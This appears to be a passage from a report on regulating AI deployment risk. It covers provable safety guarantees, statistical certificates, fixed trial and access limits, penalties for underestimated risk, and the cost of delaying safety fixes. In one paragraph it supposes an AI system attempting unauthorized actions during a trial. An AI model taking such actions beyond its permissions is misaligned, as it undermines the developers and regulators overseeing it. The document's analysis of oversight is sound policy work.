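If a developer could prove a ceiling on risk, it would not need to estimate the risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and others, describes a way to do this with three parts:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof or a similar quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

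If a proof showed that a configuration could cause no more than 5 × 10⁻³ severe incidents a year, a 14-day trial could add at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ incidents. A developer could add up these upper bounds for all the trials in a year. The total might overstate the risk, but it would understate it only if the world model or the specification was wrong.

An update can invalidate the proof, which applies only to one system in one model of the world. Retraining produces a different system. A new tool changes what the system can affect, so the old world model may leave out the most important consequences. The developer would have to prove again that the ceiling holds before each trial. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a world model as they learn, in a form that allows continued checking, but presents this as a vision for future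 research.

Another approach is to prove something about the software around the model. If a payment gate can't let through more than $10,000 a day, that limit still holds when the developer replaces the model, as long as the new model has no other way to pay. This puts a firm limit on one kind of harm, but not on harm the gate doesn't control, such as bad medical advice.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest statistical certificates instead of proofs. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. Tests would give an upper bound on the system's failure rate without requiring knowledge of its internals. Levy and Perl demonstrated the method on an automatic braking system.

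Without further assumptions, it takes about 30,000 tests with no failures to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Levy and Perl need fewer tests because they assume that certain scores from the network follow a bell curve. They check this assumption, but it does not hold for every kind of input. Their certificate covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, so it would suit a braking system better than a chatbot that people try to misuse. The network would also need new tests after any update.

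### Limits without probabilities

A developer can limit a trial without calculating its risk. For example, it could release a new tool to 500 vetted users for at most 14 days, and let the tool read files but not change them. These limits make serious harm less likely and restrict how much harm is possible, and they don't become weaker if a risk estimate is wrong by a factor of 30.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes limits on who may obtain which capabilities. It notes that developers' current frameworks cover what developers must do as models improve but include little about who may use those models. For example, a developer could give tools that change other people's computers only to users whose identity it has checked, regardless of how high it thinks the risk is.

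Nuclear practice also uses fixed rules, such as the 30-day maximum. The NRC judges a change to the technical specifications by five principles, one of which concerns the size of the risk increase. Others include compliance with the regulations and monitoring after the change.

Fixed limits don't measure risk, so a developer can't use them to tell which of two plans is safer. A simple budget could count user-days, which are easy to add up over a year. A trial with 500 users for 14 days would use 7,000, and a trial with 5,000 users for seven days would use 35,000. But a day with a tool that operates servers is much more dangerous than a day with one that reads calendars, so the developer would need separate allowances for different permissions. The developer would have to set these by judgement, as engineers did with the first completion times.

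### Charging developers for underestimates

A numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps so that no one assessor controls the total. A regulator could also penalize a company whose estimate was too low.

A penalty that applies only after an accident would be a weak deterrent. In the example with the thirtyfold error, a severe incident happens in about one trial in 460. If a more careful estimate would cost the company $1 million in delays, the fine would have to exceed about $460 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that cost. A small company could go bankrupt and never pay it.

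The NRC bases its findings on how far an operator underestimated the risk, so it doesn't have to wait for an accident. The same approach could work if an AI developer's risk assessment didn't account for a missing classifier, because an inspector could show the omission from the company's records. It would be harder to apply if the inspector and the company disagreed about how likely a new tool was to cause a disaster, because the inspector's estimate might be no better than the company's.

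A regulator could also test how well companies forecast events that happen often. Before a trial, a company would forecast how many unauthorized actions its system would attempt, and it would pay a penalty if the count was far higher. A company that forecast two and observed 60 would learn of its error within two weeks. The penalty would give companies a reason to improve their estimates of near misses, but a company could estimate those well and still be wrong about rare disasters.

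### The cost of delay

Strict limits can also add risk by delaying an update that makes a system safer. Suppose attackers have found a way past a model's safeguards, which adds 1 × 10⁻² severe incidents a year until the developer fixes it. A fix is ready, but it has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would add 2 × 10⁻² severe incidents a year. The developer needs 14 days to find such a fault, either by testing the fix before release or by monitoring it afterwards.

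| | Original flaw adds 1 × 10⁻² per year | Original flaw adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Release the fix now | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Test it for 14 days first | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

Waiting is ten times as risky as releasing the fix for the serious flaw, but safer for the minor one. The two choices are equally risky when the flaw adds 1 × 10⁻³ a year, which is the 5 percent chance of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do.

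This comparison requires less accurate estimates than a budget does. If the developer underestimated both kinds of harm by a factor of 30, it would still make the right choice. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that risk models can give different estimates of the total damage and still identify the same precaution as best.

A budget that counted only the 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ from releasing the fix could block the release late in the year, when the developer had little allowance left. An AI budget would need to exempt such fixes, as Google's example error budget policy does, but developers could then label ordinary updates as fixes. They might have to record the comparison before release so that someone could check it later.

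Delaying an update can also delay its benefits. If an update helped doctors notice a dangerous drug combination, for example, patients' health would suffer with each week of testing. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could be looser where the benefits are greater. Maritime regulators have done something similar, using company revenue to estimate benefits, but much of the value of a scientific advance may never appear as revenue. A stricter limit makes dangerous updates less likely to reach users, but makes developers more likely to delay harmless and useful ones. Koessler and colleagues regard this balance as a value judgement, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it.
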